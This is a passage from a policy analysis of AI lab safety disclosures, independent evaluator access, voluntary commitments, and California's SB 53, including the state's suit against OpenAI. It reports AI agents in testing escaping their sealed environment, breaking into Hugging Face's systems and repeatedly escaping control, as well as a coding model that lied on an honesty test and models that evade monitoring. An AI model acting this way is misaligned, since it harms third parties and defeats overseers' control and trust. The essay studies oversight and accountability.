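There is at least some evidence that journalists and specialists learn from these reports. Anthropic's August Risk Report was 186 pages long. Most news coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, while The Next Web considered the gap in the bioweapon filters more serious. Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviews system cards, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of these reports and had been wrong. He found a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. A few attentive readers can therefore learn a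 good deal and pass some of it on to a larger audience, though these examples don't show how much of it that audience remembers or acts on.

Missing documents have proved useful too. Fortune's reporters could ask Google about Gemini's missing safety report because the company had promised one, and the UK lawmakers based their letter on the same omission. Evidence of how regulators use disclosures is only starting to emerge, with the accusations that OpenAI has breached SB 53.

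### What evaluators with more access have found

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

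The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it misled readers by leaving out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

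The same day, METR published a broader assessment, and AP (2026) reported its main finding to a general audience. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable and arguably concerns safety. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one was right. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement as long as METR is independent and competent.

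The terms of access therefore matter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can require some redactions, but METR may say when Anthropic has used that power and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material. Without this right, readers could not tell a thin report from a heavily redacted one.

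An earlier METR review shows how this kind of notice helps. In October, METR (2025) described how OpenAI had responded to its advice on testing an open model. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considered drafts confidential. METR's conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some of the evidence of whether its advice had made a difference. Because METR disclosed the removal and OpenAI's reason for it, readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

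OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Some of the projects are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

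Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what to look for, especially when the company itself has missed something.

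A dispute about access followed within weeks. Apollo had planned for six of its staff to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the study is inconclusive, Apollo can at least tell the public whether restricted access was the reason.

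## Does disclosure change what labs do, with and without enforcement?

When AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions covering the eight commitments, which ranged from outside testing to watermarking. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

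The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 had published nothing that earned a point.

These scores measure only the compliance that outsiders can see, so a company with excellent security that keeps quiet about it scores zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories also do little model development of their own, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything either, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what companies were doing before they signed. They suggest that signatories of future pledges report after, say, six months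 on what they have done, which would make it easier to tell new precautions from old ones.

### More documents, or safer conduct?

Outside pressure gets companies to publish. Twelve developers issued safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and several disclosed more when the transparency index team asked. The evidence that companies then behave more safely is much weaker.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is mixed evidence on whether disclosure changes what labs do. The published policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain danger thresholds, and Anthropic introduced bioweapon filters under this rule in May 2025, though it might have built them anyway. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had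 created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

Gallagher recounts this episode in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to labs' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones. She also describes a simpler failure at xAI, which in August 2025 published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Publishing the rule let outsiders spot the apparent breach, but they had no way to make xAI respond to it.

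### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking promises like these. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

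The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. It covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

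The company must also publish a report by the time it releases each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this rule, unless Google could show that its "experimental" release was mainly for testing. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

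Other information goes only to the state. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the quarterly summaries of internal risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests. The public will first learn about them from an anonymised summary due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

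A large developer that breaks these rules, violates its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue. Gallagher points out that investors value OpenAI at $730 billion, so the fine is unlikely to deter it, though a public court case might.

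The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, but it requires no routine inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York and Illinois have followed California in relying on published frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU's code of practice is stricter about content, since companies that sign it must give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

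### Two accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at this rating against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous".

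In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the one that SB 53 requires. It names four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and describes risk tiers from one to three. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, because the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned no tiers in any category. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies may choose their own rules but must then "follow through" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

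The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes part of this allegation hard to prove. The company says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model. It defines tiers for only three of the four categories, calling its approach to manipulation "exploratory", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too.

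The Midas Project has a stronger argument under SB 53 itself, which requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments it conducts under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI's framework says the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made those estimates for Astra, readers should be able to find them.

The missing tier matters most for loss of control. Readers can infer Astra's cybersecurity tier because OpenAI rated the model "Critical" in that category under the older Preparedness Framework, which defines "Critical" much as the new framework defines tier three. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no loss-of-control assessment. The new framework places a model in at least tier two if it can reliably evade monitoring, and in tier three if monitors cannot rule out that it is evading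 them. OpenAI has disclosed some of the evidence about how hard Astra is to monitor, but not its conclusion about which tier applies.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI could also argue that the deception tests in its system cards count as a summary of the loss-of-control assessment. A court would have to decide whether test results are enough without an overall judgement of the risk.

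Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. Before the law took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear", and OpenAI's two disputes illustrate the problem.

### Does enforcing self-written rules make them vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules can protect itself by following them or by promising less. Some labs seem to have promised less in the documents that bind them. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher says this document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI says its own legal document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements"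 and that its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further.

Labs can have innocent reasons to keep two documents, since the law defines catastrophic risk and frontier models differently than the labs do internally. OpenAI's legal document also covers loss of control and manipulation, two of the risks specified in the EU's code. So regulation has led OpenAI to address more risks, even if its commitments on some of them are loose.

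Companies' frameworks were already vague before enforcement began. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", so it is hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their word. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best practice on each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

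The frameworks have also become weaker over time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared every important change with the developer's own account of it. About 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to identify 64 per cent of the changes clearly, or 30 per cent if mentioning the general subject is enough. They were less likely to announce a weakening than a strengthening.

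Zhu's method probably makes the trend look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. Even so, the imbalance is large. Zhu did not test whether SB 53 caused the imbalance, and competition is another possible explanation. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the February revision by saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

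SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes adding that requirement, which would take little effort to meet and would make it much harder for a company to weaken its framework unnoticed. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons when it revises its voluntary policy. It also publishes a list of changes to its legally binding document, but readers can't check the list because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions.

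### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had intended it to reveal dangers of roughly this kind. But the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

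The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of its four parts require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model can therefore attack another company without triggering a report if the damage is limited. This is an odd threshold, because near misses are among the most useful evidence a regulator can have.

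OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Voluntary disclosure worked here, but OpenAI would have struggled to keep the attack secret. The company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An incident inside a lab, with no outside victim, would be much easier to conceal.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The proposal defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face hack but might not cover agents that attack only their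 own developer's systems. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also had an interest in shaping a change that was probably coming anyway.

Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the attack. This is some of the clearest evidence of a lab changing its practices, but a public failure prompted the change, and SB 53's reporting requirement did not help expose that failure.

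### California goes to court

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. By early October his office had subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its security and the risks of its models, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had reportedly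 made 27 such incidents public. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. Before the suit, it said publicly that it complied with SB 53, invested heavily in safeguards and wanted the law to cover incidents like this one.

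The cover page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Unfair-competition law lets the state act against businesses that mislead the public on any subject or that violate other statutes, so SB 53 may still matter to the case. For now, though, California's most forceful response to a lab's safety failures relies on general laws that long predate SB 53.

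If the state wins, labs will have to assume that a court may check their published safety claims against internal records. That would make disclosure more binding than SB 53's fines do. If an investigation did find three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published, that would also show how little outsiders can learn without legal powers.

The suit could also lead companies to disclose less. SB 53 sets a minimum, but much of the most useful material, such as Anthropic's long risk reports and the labs' accounts of their own break-ins, goes beyond it. A cautious lawyer might now advise a lab to cut whatever the law does not require. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information, so saying less carries legal risk too. Labs voluntarily disclosed several incidents in the summer, before the suit, and its effect will be clearer once we see whether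 they continue.

### How much further should the law go?

In Carnegie's guide to SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California should learn from disclosure before it adds firmer duties. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure that it hears about serious incidents. The July attack strengthens their case on incidents. It also reveals a weakness in relying on disclosure to learn first, because a law meant to gather evidence did not capture one of the most important events of its first year.

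Others worry more about fixing the wrong rules in place. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, he objected that it would place a blanket restriction on frontier AI and did not fit the pace of technological change. The policy analyst Dean Ball has similarly argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, since legislators cannot yet say what the best technical standards are. (Ball advised on the Carnegie guide and now works at OpenAI.) Cost is a further concern, because large labs can absorb new compliance work more easily than small competitors. But SB 53's revenue threshold spares smaller companies its heavier duties, so this objection is weaker against disclosure than against costly technical requirements that apply more widely.

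Supporters of outside audits think someone needs to check what labs disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. The idea has political support, and under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

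An auditor needs a standard to audit against. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because it requires so little. She prefers the financial accounting model, in which an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The comparison is useful, but accountants have had far longer to agree on how to measure profit than AI researchers have had to agree on how to measure loss of control.

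Wiener, who argues for binding safety duties, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. It is unclear how the bill would have affected the July attack. A competent audit might have found the flaws that California alleges in OpenAI's test environment. The shutdown requirement would have helped only once somebody noticed the escape, and OpenAI itself says Hugging Face noticed first. The liability provision would probably not have applied to a break-in of this size, though the threat of liability might have made OpenAI more careful.
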